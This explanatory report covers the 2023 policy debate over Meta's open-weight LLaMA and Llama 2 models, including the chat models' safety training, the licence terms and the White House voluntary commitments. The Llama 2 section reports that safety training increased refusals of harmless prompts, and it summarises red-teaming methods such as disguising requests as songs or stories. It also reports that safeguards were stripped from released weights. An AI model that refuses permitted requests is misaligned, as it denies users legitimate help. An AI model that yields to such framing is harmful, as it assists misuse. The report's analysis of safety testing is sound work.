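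Christopher Manning, the director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not consider its release an unacceptable risk. He argued that the model was smaller and less capable than the largest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than existing open models. He also said it is often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. LLaMA scored much higher than GPT-NeoX on MMLU, which weakens his comparison with existing open models, but his comparison with the largest closed systems holds up better.

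Vipul Ved Prakash questioned whether criminals would bother with LLaMA, saying spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. His company, Together, was building open models and had reproduced LLaMA's training dataset, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome, but he had also helped create a widely used anti-spam system. His argument is plausible for millions of identical advertisements but less convincing for the senators' example, a personal plea for money, where a model could help a fraudster adapt the story to each victim.

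In the New York Times article, LeCun responded to the worry about misuse by arguing that nobody can prevent people from creating false or dangerous material, but that social networks can stop it from spreading. This approach works best for public posts on platforms such as Facebook. It does little to stop malware or a private message to someone's parents, and it relies on platforms recognising the material in time.

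Manning and Falcon both asked what restricting Meta would achieve when other organisations were publishing models too. On May 31 the Technology Innovation Institute, backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had released a 40-billion-parameter model, also called Falcon, that both men considered better than LLaMA. William Falcon asked whether the US government would tell the Emirates not to publish. This is a serious objection to any rule that binds only American companies. But the Emirati model came out three months after LLaMA, so its release is not evidence that Meta's decision in February made no difference at the time.

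Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" with an implied threat. He feared that lawmakers would next pressure the companies that host open models or do business with their developers, and so regulate open models without passing a law. The letter was addressed only to Meta, so his prediction went beyond what the senators had done. But his description of how such letters work is fair, because companies have reasons to listen to senators who cannot yet compel them.

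The best reply to these critics is that the senators had mostly asked about Meta's process. It is reasonable to expect a company to consider the foreseeable consequences before it does something irreversible, even if the product later proves fairly harmless. None of the people VentureBeat quoted claimed that Meta had assessed those consequences. Manning, who supported the release, also wanted government and the AI community to develop rules and norms for everyone who builds or uses large models. Those rules would require someone to ask questions much like those in the letter.

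### Meta's response

Meta does not appear to have answered the nine questions publicly, though it may have replied in private. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told employees the same week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research.

The following week VentureBeat cited a report by The Information that Meta was preparing to make the next version of LLaMA available for commercial use. A commercial licence would remove the research-only restriction that Meta had described in February as a way to prevent misuse. Zuckerberg also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLaMA or its underlying language model would power AI agents for small businesses and creators on Meta's apps.

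On June 16, the day after the senators' deadline, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that generates audio, but kept it closed "because of the potential risks of misuse". Axios' *AI's next battle* (2023) reported this decision alongside a statement by Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, that the company had released more than 1,000 AI models, libraries and datasets for researchers.

Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox partly answers the senators' sixth question. The company evidently believed that some models were too risky to publish, and it was willing to withhold them without a legal requirement. But Meta explained the decision only briefly and did not say what level of risk would justify keeping a model closed or why LLaMA had fallen below it. One possible difference is that imitating a voice is an obvious aid to fraud, while a general language model has many uses and its dangers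 are harder to specify in advance.

### The White House and the fear of synthetic biology

Axios reported on June 26 that the White House and some experts feared open models could help with dangerous work in synthetic biology, the design and alteration of living things, that could contribute to a pandemic. It said top government officials were "freaked out" by the national security implications. Axios did not name the officials or mention a proposed rule, so the report is better evidence of the administration's mood than of its policy.

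This fear differed from the concerns of Blumenthal and Hawley, who had not mentioned biology. They had written about fraud, malware, harassment and sexual images, which people were already producing with AI. Harms such as fraud usually occur as many separate cases, so officials have time to count them and adjust the rules. A pandemic could do enormous damage before anyone had gathered such evidence, and by then nobody could recall the weights. The possibility of a single catastrophe is therefore a stronger reason to test a model before its release, provided the model could help someone cause one. Axios cited no test showing that LLaMA or any other released model could do so.

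Axios also doubted that the government could stop the spread of open models. It counted at least 37 open language models, including Falcon and Aquila, a multilingual model that the Beijing Academy of AI had released on June 9. The American company Mosaic had just published another that it said outperformed the original GPT-3. Axios argued that governments hostile to the United States would not cooperate with a restriction, and that small American companies would bear much of the burden. It concluded that open models were an important counterweight to closed ones but were best suited to low-risk uses, a limit that no developer can enforce once the weights are public.

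### Delangue's testimony to the House

Open models got a more sympathetic reception in the House of Representatives. On June 22, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face testified to the Science Committee at a hearing on AI innovation and the national interest. VentureBeat reported that in his opening statement he called open science and open-source AI "extremely aligned with the American values and interests". The other witnesses came from the RAND Corporation, the investment firm Lux Capital, Harvard University and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

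Delangue argued that openness had driven recent progress in AI and pointed to PyTorch, a free software library for building and training models. He also said that open models "prevent black-box systems" and make companies more accountable. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023) described Hugging Face as a company with a mission to "democratize good machine learning". The company's business also benefited when developers published models on its platform.

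PyTorch is better evidence for sharing code than for sharing weights, since people who build models with it still have to pay for training. The claim about black boxes also needs qualifying, because published weights let outsiders check a developer's claims but don't make a model easy to interpret.

### The FTC on competition

The senators had warned that closed development could entrench large companies. At the end of the month, staff in the FTC's Bureau of Competition and Office of Technology published a joint blog post explaining how that might happen. Reuters covered the post on June 29 in *US antitrust enforcer says generative AI 'raises competition concerns'* (2023). The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law, but the post created no new rules.

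FTC staff identified three inputs that a few companies might control: data, skilled workers and computing power. Their post cited low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as one method that lets a developer fine-tune a model on consumer-grade graphics processors, but the developer still needs a base model. A small company can train its own at great cost, make a deal with a company that has one, or use a publicly available one.

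The staff thought that public base models could open up the market if they were about as good as private ones. In their view, open image generators had already met that condition. After these appeared in 2022, developers improved them so quickly that they overtook the closed models that had inspired them. The same post acknowledged that malicious users had removed the built-in restrictions from such models and made intimate images of people without their consent.

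The staff also warned about companies that are "open first, closed later". A company can give a product away to attract users and gain data and scale, then close it once customers depend on it and competitors have fallen behind. The staff did not mention Meta, but the warning is relevant to any large company that publishes models while running its own platforms.

The tactic would be less effective with model weights, since a business could keep running an old LLaMA model on its own computers even if Meta stopped publishing new ones. But that model would become outdated, and the business would have to find another supplier or pay to train its own to keep up.

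## Llama 2, released on July 18, 2023

Six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses. The release included chat models that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, base models without that training, and a long paper on how Meta had built and tested the models.

### What Meta published

Meta had approved users of the original LLaMA case by case and forbidden commercial use. Meta (2023) offered Llama 2's weights and starting code free for research and commercial use. Microsoft, which Meta called its preferred partner, added Llama 2 to its Azure cloud service, and users could also get it through Amazon Web Services and Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, users had to share their contact details with Meta before downloading, but they no longer had to be researchers.

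Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. Llama 2 received more than 150,000 download requests in about a week, according to *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (Al-Dahle, 2023).

Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model*, presented the release as a surrender to the leak of LLaMA, writing that Meta "gave up trying to order the tide to go back". Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, starting before the leak. The leak therefore did not prompt the model, though it may have influenced the terms of the release.

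The technical changes were modest. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, of which Meta released all but the 34-billion version. Meta trained each model on two trillion tokens, 40 per cent more than the largest LLaMA, and doubled the amount of text a model can take into account at once, to about 4,000 tokens. The training data came from publicly available sources and excluded data from Meta's own products and some sites with a lot of personal information. Meta released the weights more openly than it had LLaMA's but disclosed less about the data, since the LLaMA paper had named its sources and this one does not.

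### How Meta trained the chat models

Touvron and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on 27,540 examples in which a paid annotator had written both a prompt and a good answer. They found these examples worked better than millions from existing datasets.

The next stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose the better one. Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons and used them, with some public data, to train two reward models, programs that score answers. One scored helpfulness and the other scored safety, because an answer can be both helpful and dangerous, such as instructions for making a bomb.

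The reward models learned by reducing this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂ − *m*)

Here *r*₁ is the score of the answer the annotator preferred, *r*₂ is the score of the other answer, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin *m* is larger when the annotator had a strong preference. The loss falls as *r*₁ rises relative to *r*₂, so the reward model learns to score preferred answers higher than the others, with a wider gap when the preference is strong.

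The team then used the scores to improve the chat model over five rounds. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned it and the smaller models on its highest-scoring answers. In the last round the team added a second method, which repeatedly adjusted the model towards higher scores while penalising large departures from its earlier behaviour. During this step the safety score took priority if the prompt was risky or the safety score was below 0.15. At that threshold the safety model caught 55 per cent of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set, and 89 per cent of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

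The team also put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before risky prompts, collected the more careful answers this produced, and fine-tuned the model to give them without the instruction.

One example in the paper resembles the senators' complaint about LLaMA. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of the chat model wrote a plea from a traveller who had been robbed. The final version refused. Adding more safety examples did not reduce the model's average helpfulness score, but made it refuse more harmless requests. These false refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 per cent, but much more common on a set of 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

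### Red-teaming

More than 350 people, including Meta employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors, red-teamed the models. Some were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, civil rights and creative writing. They tried to get the models to help with planning crimes, human trafficking and controlled substances, and they tested for sexually explicit content, privacy violations and unqualified medical or financial advice.

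Their methods included misspelled questions, hypothetical scenarios and long conversations. Early versions of the model often produced harmful content when a tester asked for it as a song or story, or phrased the request in positive and empowering language. The team used the results of each exercise to train the model further. On the 7-billion-parameter model, successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. At that rate, a patient user would still succeed about once every two hours.

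Testers also checked whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues called the findings "marginal" and said they had mitigated them. This danger most worried the White House in June, but the paper covers it in a sentence or two and gives no scores, so outsiders could not judge how hard the testers had tried or how much the models offered beyond a web search.

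Meta delayed the 34-billion-parameter models because it had not had time to red-team them sufficiently. The delay shows that Meta treated red-teaming as a condition of release. Capability was not the reason, since Meta released the stronger 70-billion-parameter model on July 18.

### What the safety tests found

For the main safety test, the team wrote about 2,000 prompts intended to provoke harmful answers. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the team counted an answer as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2. The Llama 2 chat models had violation rates comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT and several open-weight models. The Llama 2 chat models did worse in long conversations than on single questions, and worse on unqualified advice than on crime or hate.

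A low violation rate does not always mean that a model handles risky questions well. The open-weight model Falcon and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model both had rates of about 4 per cent. But Falcon's answers tended to be only a sentence or two long, which left less room for harmful content and also made them less useful.

Touvron and colleagues also ran automatic tests of truthfulness and toxicity. The table compares the largest models with the first LLaMA and ChatGPT.

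| Model | Truthful and informative answers, per cent | Toxic output, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65B (base) | 48.71 | 21.77 |
| Llama 2, 70B (base) | 50.18 | 24.60 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70B | 64.14 | 0.01 |
| ChatGPT | 78.46 | 0.20 |

Chat training almost eliminated toxic output on this test, but the new base model was slightly more toxic than the old one. The team thought this might be because it had left toxic text in the training data so developers could use the model for tasks such as detecting hate speech. It warned that the base models needed significant safety training before anyone deployed them.

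Meta acknowledged in the paper that it had tested only in English, which made up about 90 per cent of the training data. It also acknowledged that the raters' judgements were subjective and that their content standards probably favoured Llama 2. It told developers to run their own safety tests for each application.

More fundamentally, all these results describe only the chat models as Meta released them. Researchers reported later in 2023 that such safeguards could be removed cheaply once a model's weights were public. Someone who wanted a model without refusals could also download the base version.

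### How far Llama 2 stood from the frontier

The paper compares the largest base model with closed models, using scores that OpenAI and Google had published. The table gives percentages, with a dash where the paper has no figure. PaLM 2-L is the largest version of Google's PaLM 2.

| Test | Llama 2, 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 | 78.3 |
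| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 | 80.7 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 51.2 | – | – | 65.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 85.0 | – | – | 86.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 33.0 | – | – | 37.5 |

Llama 2 roughly matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU and school mathematics but was much worse at writing code. It was well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, and got more than five times as many questions wrong as GPT-4 on the mathematics test. Its gap with PaLM 2 was smallest on general knowledge, which depends more on recall than on reasoning.

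In conversation, Llama 2 nearly matched GPT-3.5. Raters compared the largest chat model with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. They preferred Llama 2 in 36 per cent of cases and called 31.5 per cent a tie, leaving about 32.5 per cent for ChatGPT. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, so they didn't test one of Llama 2's clearest weaknesses.

Llama 2 was a clear advance among open-weight models. The Emirati model Falcon, with 40 billion parameters, scored 55.4 on MMLU in Meta's evaluation. Even the first LLaMA had scored higher, which casts doubt on the claim by two critics of the senators' letter that Falcon was the better model.

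Llama 2 gave the public few abilities that paying OpenAI customers did not already have. Its marginal risk came mainly from offering abilities close to GPT-3.5's without the controls of a closed service. The capability gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4 also affects whether the July commitments, announced three days later, covered it.

### The licence

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, and they own the changes they make. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence. Meta gives no warranty and accepts no liability, and users must cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use.

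Two clauses protect Meta against competitors. Under one, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in June 2023 needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, named Snapchat and TikTok among the services that the clause seemed to exclude. Because the count was fixed at the release date, a start-up that later passed 700 million users could keep using Llama 2. Meta kept the threshold for later models but moved the date. Its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* counts users in the month before that model's release.

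The other clause forbids using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, except versions of Llama 2. A developer therefore could not train a competing model on Llama 2's answers, the way Stanford had trained Alpaca on an OpenAI model's answers.

The licence also requires users to follow Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policy bans four broad kinds of conduct:

- breaking the law or violating other people's rights, including terrorism, child exploitation, harassment and malware;
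- activities that risk death or injury, including military uses, weapons, illegal drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure;
- deception, including fraud, disinformation, spam, impersonation and presenting the model's output as written by a person;
- failing to tell end users about known dangers of an AI system.

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) noted that these bans closely match the risks that Meta's safety training targeted. The chat models therefore refuse much of what the policy prohibits, while the base models have no safeguard except the policy. If someone breaks the policy, Meta can end the licence and require them to delete the files. But, as with Stable Diffusion's licence, Meta will seldom know who has broken the terms.

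### Why many denied that it was open source

Meta called Llama 2 "open source" throughout its announcement. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, asked it to correct this. The organisation's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* explains that an open-source licence may not discriminate against people or groups, or against fields of activity. The 700-million-user clause breaks the first rule, and the acceptable use policy breaks the second. In the organisation's view, Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

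Others agreed. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* reported that EleutherAI praised the licence as Meta's most permissive yet but accused the company of spreading misinformation about it. The Register's opinion piece *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) called the model "open but ultimately proprietary". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was far more open than other leading language models of recent years.

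The dispute had practical consequences because a business that builds on open-source software does not need to ask whether its industry is allowed to use it. The Open Source Initiative argued that nobody can predict which uses will prove valuable, and that Meta's bans on controlled substances and critical infrastructure could block beneficial work. But a licence that met its definition could not have forbidden people to use Llama 2 for weapons or fraud, which is the kind of restriction worried politicians would expect.

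About a year later, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* found that the licences for the Llama 3 models still did not meet the definition of open source.

### Meta's case for openness

Meta argued that openness would spread the benefits of AI to businesses and researchers who could not afford to train a model like Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues added that sharing the models would save others the cost and emissions of repeating the training, which had taken 3.3 million processor-hours. It had also emitted an estimated 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which Meta said it had offset.

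Meta also claimed that openness was safer. Zuckerberg wrote that when software is open, "more people can scrutinize it to identify and fix potential issues", according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook parent Meta makes public its ChatGPT rival Llama*. Publishing the weights helps outsiders find problems, but Meta cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI had come to the opposite conclusion. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise" (quoted in Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). His forecast was about stronger models, and Meta's wording did not contradict it, because the company repeatedly defended opening "today's" models and did not promise to publish every future one.

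Both sides had commercial motives. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that critics saw the secrecy of Google and OpenAI as a way to stifle competition. It also noted that Meta stood to gain because outsiders would do some of its development and safety work, and Llama could become the basis for many other products, as Android had for phones. Meta also expected to earn money from cloud companies that hosted the model. The 700-million-user clause probably helped with this, since the largest of those companies would need Meta's permission.

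Meta (2023) published a three-sentence statement of support signed by about 100 people. It said that open innovation brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust" to AI, and did not mention misuse. The signatories included professors at Berkeley and Harvard, executives from NVIDIA, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, the founders of Dropbox and Shopify, and seven people from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Emirati minister for AI, whose government backed Falcon, also signed, but no American official did. OpenUK (2023), which represents Britain's open technology industry, joined the statement too, so the open-source world was not united against Meta.

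Many signatories had a direct interest in the release. Chipmakers sell more hardware when more companies run their own models, and investors want their start-ups to have a free alternative to OpenAI. The list is good evidence of demand for Llama 2 but provides little evidence about its safety.

In comments to the US government, Meta (2024) added an argument about national interest that its July 2023 announcement had not included. It wrote that federal agencies were building tools on Llama 2, and that American models could become the standard for developers around the world.

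### What the senators had asked for

With the release, Meta indirectly answered some of the senators' questions. Their complaint that Meta had published little about safety no longer applied, because Meta described the chat models' training and testing at length in the paper. Meta also said it had not used its customers' data to train the models.

On other points Meta moved further from what the senators seemed to want. They had asked how it vetted researchers and prevented leaks, and Meta in effect responded by dropping the restrictions that the leak had broken. They had also asked about offering an API instead of the weights. Meta made Llama 2 available through cloud services with content filters, but it still let people download the weights. Its policy invited people to report violations, which is a weak substitute for monitoring how people use a model.

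Meta also left the senators' main concern largely unanswered. They had accused it of releasing LLaMA without assessing what would happen once the model spread. Touvron and colleagues wrote that releasing language models openly, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society". They supported this with general arguments for openness and tests of the chat models, but did not estimate how much harm people might do with the base models or altered copies. Nor did Meta say how capable a model would have to be for the company to keep its weights private.

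## The White House commitments of July 21, 2023 and model weights

Three days after releasing Llama 2, Meta joined six other companies at the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. Commitment 3 calls for protecting model weights against theft and leaks, but does not restrict a company from publishing its own weights. Most of the commitments apply only to models more powerful than the best in the industry, and Llama 2 was well below that level.

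### Two documents from one announcement

The other signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House had left Meta out of its May meeting with chief executives. This time it invited Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

The White House published the companies' promises in a short document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and summarised them for the public in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The two differ in ways that matter to developers of open-weight models, and some commentators quoted the fact sheet as if its wording were part of the commitments.

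Neither document created a legal duty. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. The Associated Press's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) reported that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, wrote in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge than meets the eye* (2023) that the administration could do little more than publicly shame a company that broke its commitments.

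### Which models the commitments cover

Under a scope clause before the list, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists released models as reference points, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

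Five of the eight commitments contain the words "in scope" or "within scope", which tie them to this clause. The other three apply to a company regardless of which models it makes.

| Commitment | Limited by the scope clause? | What it means for a company that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with outside experts | Yes | Test each major public release in scope, including for help with weapons and cyberattacks |
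| 2. Share information about risks | No | Join or set up a forum on safety standards |
| 3. Protect unreleased weights | Yes | Guard the files until publication |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to report flaws | Yes | Offer rewards, though the company cannot correct copies that people have downloaded |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Yes | Build in a watermark or a record of origin, which users may be able to remove |
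| 6. Publish reports on capabilities and limits | Yes | Publish a report for each significant release in scope |
| 7. Research bias, privacy and other social risks | No | A general duty that does not depend on how the company releases models |
| 8. Use AI to address major social problems | No | No effect on decisions about weights |

The limited commitments also contain a few general promises. Under commitment 1, the companies agreed to support research on how AI systems reach their decisions and on making them harder to misuse. Under commitment 5, they agreed to work with standards bodies on ways to identify AI-generated media.

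The duties Meta took on at once were therefore mostly the vague ones. Under commitment 7, for example, companies agree "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams and protect children. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this wording so broad that it was difficult to judge whether a company had complied.

Commitment 2 is more concrete because it includes a promise to join a forum. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Meta was not a founding member, but this did not breach the commitment, which has no deadline and lets companies choose their own forum or mechanism.

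### What "current" means

"Current" in the phrase "current industry frontier" could refer to July 2023 or to the time when a company makes its decision. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover any later model more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, even if competitors have since released much more powerful ones. If it means the time of the decision, they cover only a model more powerful than everything else available then.

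Neither document settles whether the frontier is fixed or moves as models improve. The list of named models and the phrase "currently released" that introduces it support a fixed frontier, since a list of products would soon be out of date if the threshold were meant to rise. But the names follow "e.g.", so they are examples and not a definition, and "frontier" normally means something that advances. The companies also meant the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, which could take years.

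Whether the frontier is fixed at its 2023 level or moves with new releases could matter a great deal to Meta. If OpenAI released a model better than GPT-4 and Meta then trained one that fell between the two, a fixed frontier would require Meta to red-team its model, protect the weights before release and publish a report. A moving frontier would require none of this, and a company that always came second would never be subject to the five limited commitments, however powerful its models became. With a fixed frontier, however, ordinary models would eventually pass the 2023 level, and the commitments would cover much of what the companies made.

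Commitment 3 applies to weights before release, so a company has to decide whether a model is in scope while still developing it. If a competitor then releases a stronger model, the frontier moves and the unreleased model drops out of scope, so the company could in principle relax its security.

### No test for "overall more powerful"

Neither document explains how to compare the power of two models. A company could compare test scores, the amount of computing used in training, the range of tasks each model can do or the harm each could cause, and these measures may produce different rankings. Llama 2, for example, nearly matched GPT-3.5 in conversation but not in writing code.

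The word "overall" suggests that a lead in one skill is not enough. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the commitments would probably not cover specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Such systems can still be dangerous. His colleague Caleb Withers pointed to researchers who had reversed the purpose of a drug-discovery tool and found thousands of potential chemical weapons.

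The scope clause also names no audio model for comparison, even though Commitment 5 covers AI-generated sound. A month earlier, Meta had withheld its audio model Voicebox because of the risk of misuse, but readers cannot tell from the clause whether such a model is beyond the frontier.

The documents also do not say who decides, so in practice the company does. Wang and colleagues faced a related problem when they scored compliance, because the commitments lack clear criteria for whether a company has done enough. They assessed each company on its flagship model, partly because the July text named several flagships. This was practical, but they may have judged Meta and others on models that the July clause did not cover. The White House's September scope clause is easier to apply because it compares each new model with the same company's most advanced one.

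### What commitment 3 protects

The heading of commitment 3 refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Under it, the companies agree to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property. They will limit access to people whose jobs require it, and run an insider-threat detection programme in line with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. They will also store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release".

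The word "unsanctioned" leaves room for a release that the company has approved. "Unreleased" similarly limits the commitment to weights that the developer keeps private. This covers the weights of a closed model even after millions of people have used it through a website, but the duty to protect an open-weight model's weights ends on the day they are published.

Officials had reason to focus on theft. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted that the head of the National Security Agency and the US ambassador for cyberspace had both warned that adversaries such as China might steal leading companies' models. The government had already briefed AI developers on the threat. Bill Drexel of CNAS added that newer developers might not recognise how hard China would try to steal their models.

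This concern is hard to reconcile with unrestricted publication, because a foreign government does not need to steal a model it can download. Unlike theft, publication gives the weights to researchers and defenders as well as adversaries, and it allows the developer to test the model first. Still, under commitment 3, a company must protect a frontier model from theft by adversaries but may then publish it for anyone to download.

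### Where "only when intended" comes from

Kahn wrote that, under the White House commitments, weights would "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". Ee and O'Brien also attributed the words "only when intended" to the commitment. These words come from the White House's July fact sheet, not the commitments document. The fact sheet summarised commitment 3 and added that the companies "agree that it is vital" to release weights only under these conditions. The White House (2023) repeated the sentence in its September fact sheet.

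Commitment 3 and the fact sheet are worded differently, which affects what Meta had promised. Commitment 3 sets no conditions for deliberate publication, whereas the fact sheet requires the company to intend the release and consider the security risks. The fact sheet also omits the scope clause, so its sentence on weights seems to cover any model, however weak. But that sentence is the government's description of a view the companies shared, and it is not on the list of things they committed to do.

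Even as a promise, it would require little, because a company could consider a risk, decide that it is acceptable and publish the weights. The White House did not specify how thorough the assessment should be, who should carry it out or what finding should prevent a release.

The fact sheet is broader than the commitments in other places too. It says the companies commit to security testing of "their AI systems before their release", without limiting this to powerful models. It also refers to marking AI-generated content in general, while commitment 5 covers only audio and images, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out. The commitments document does not include a promise by Meta to test every future Llama model before releasing it, though someone who read only the fact sheet could reasonably conclude that Meta had made one.

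### Llama 2

The five limited commitments did not cover Llama 2 under either meaning of "current", because it was well behind GPT-4 and had come out only days before the commitments. Its weights were already public, so Commitment 3 could not have applied in any case.

Meta had still done much of what commitments 1 and 6 describe. In October, in a response prepared for the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) cited Llama 2's red-teaming and research paper as evidence of its approach. Meta's summary covered weapons and cyberattacks but did not mention whether a model can copy itself or control physical systems, which commitment 1 also lists.

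Meta said it joined because the commitments reflected "things that we have been building into our products for years". By this account, signing changed little for the company. The day before the announcement, a White House official told reporters that the commitments would in some cases change what companies were doing, according to FedScoop.

Commitment 2 was somewhat relevant to Llama 2 because it concerns sharing information on attempts to get around safeguards. Such attempts had already succeeded. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, wrote that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant had appeared online within a day of the release. Meta could tell other developers how people had altered the model, but it could not withdraw the altered copies.

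### A successor weaker than GPT-4

If Meta's next model were better than Llama 2 but still weaker than GPT-4, it would be outside the scope of the commitments whether or not the frontier moved. Meta could publish it with no red-teaming or safety report without breaking any of the eight commitments. Meta could also protect the model's files poorly before the launch, since commitment 3 would not apply to them.

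This gap matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the scope clause depends on a model's relative power, regardless of how people obtain it. A closed model slightly weaker than GPT-4 adds little to what the public can do, since people can already pay to use GPT-4. An open-weight model of the same strength would still add risk, as Llama 2 did, because people could use it without the developer's controls.

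### A leak of a model in scope

Kahn wrote that another leak like that of LLaMA's weights, which allegedly came from one of Meta's research partners, "would clearly violate the pledge". This is too strong, because the commitments cover only models more powerful than the leading public systems, as he explained earlier in the same article. LLaMA trailed the best closed models even in February, so the leak of a model with a similar standing would be outside commitment 3.

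A leak of a model in scope would not prove a violation, because the companies agreed to invest in safeguards that reduce the risk of an unapproved release and did not guarantee that there would be no leaks. A company with good security has kept the commitment even if a skilled thief steals its weights. Leaving the weights on a server that all its staff can use would break the commitment, even if nobody copied them. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept the commitment, because the companies did not promise to publish details of how they secure weights.

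The LLaMA leak raises another difficulty, because Meta had deliberately sent the weights to approved researchers outside the company, and the commitments do not define "release". If sharing the weights this way counts as a release, they were no longer "unreleased" and commitment 3 would have stopped protecting them. If it does not, Meta would have to ensure that every recipient needed the weights for their job and stored them securely, which it could hardly do with a gated download for researchers around the world. Commitment 3 would then rule out the cautious method Meta used for LLaMA while permitting the public release it chose for Llama 2.

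Kahn's claim fits the fact sheet better than the commitments document, because a leak is an unintended release and the sentence he quoted has no scope limit. But agreeing that something is vital is weaker than promising to prevent every failure. A more defensible claim is that a company would violate commitment 3 if poor security led to the leak of a model in scope.

### Deliberate publication of a model in scope

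Under the commitments, Meta could publish the weights of a model more powerful than any other if it protected the files until the release date, red-teamed the model with outside experts, reported the results and encouraged people to disclose flaws. If the model generated pictures or sound, Meta would also have to provide a way to identify them as AI-generated.

None of the commitments specifies a test result that should stop a model's release. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had not explained how red-teaming would affect their decisions. For example, the companies did not promise to brief senior managers on the results before a launch, or to let outside experts test the final version instead of an earlier one. The same gap exists for closed models, but a developer can withdraw a closed model if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

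On a strict reading of the commitments, Meta could find that its model made biological weapons easier to produce and still publish the weights. It could also leave the finding out of its public report, because commitment 6 requires companies to disclose tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible.

The strongest argument against this reading is in the introduction to the commitments, where the White House wrote that companies have a duty to "make sure their products are safe" before the public gets them. A company that knowingly published a dangerous model would clearly violate that duty. But the introduction does not define "safe", and the duty is separate from the numbered promises.

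The red-teaming in commitment 1 also leaves out a risk specific to open-weight models. A model's refusal to help with a weapon during testing is little evidence of what it will do after someone fine-tunes it. The companies promised to examine how their systems could lower the barriers to making weapons, but they did not promise to test altered copies.

Michael Depp, a research associate at CNAS, saw a similar problem with commitment 4. Users of a model like Llama 2 have to patch their own copies, so a careless report of a flaw can alert attackers to it while many copies are still unpatched.

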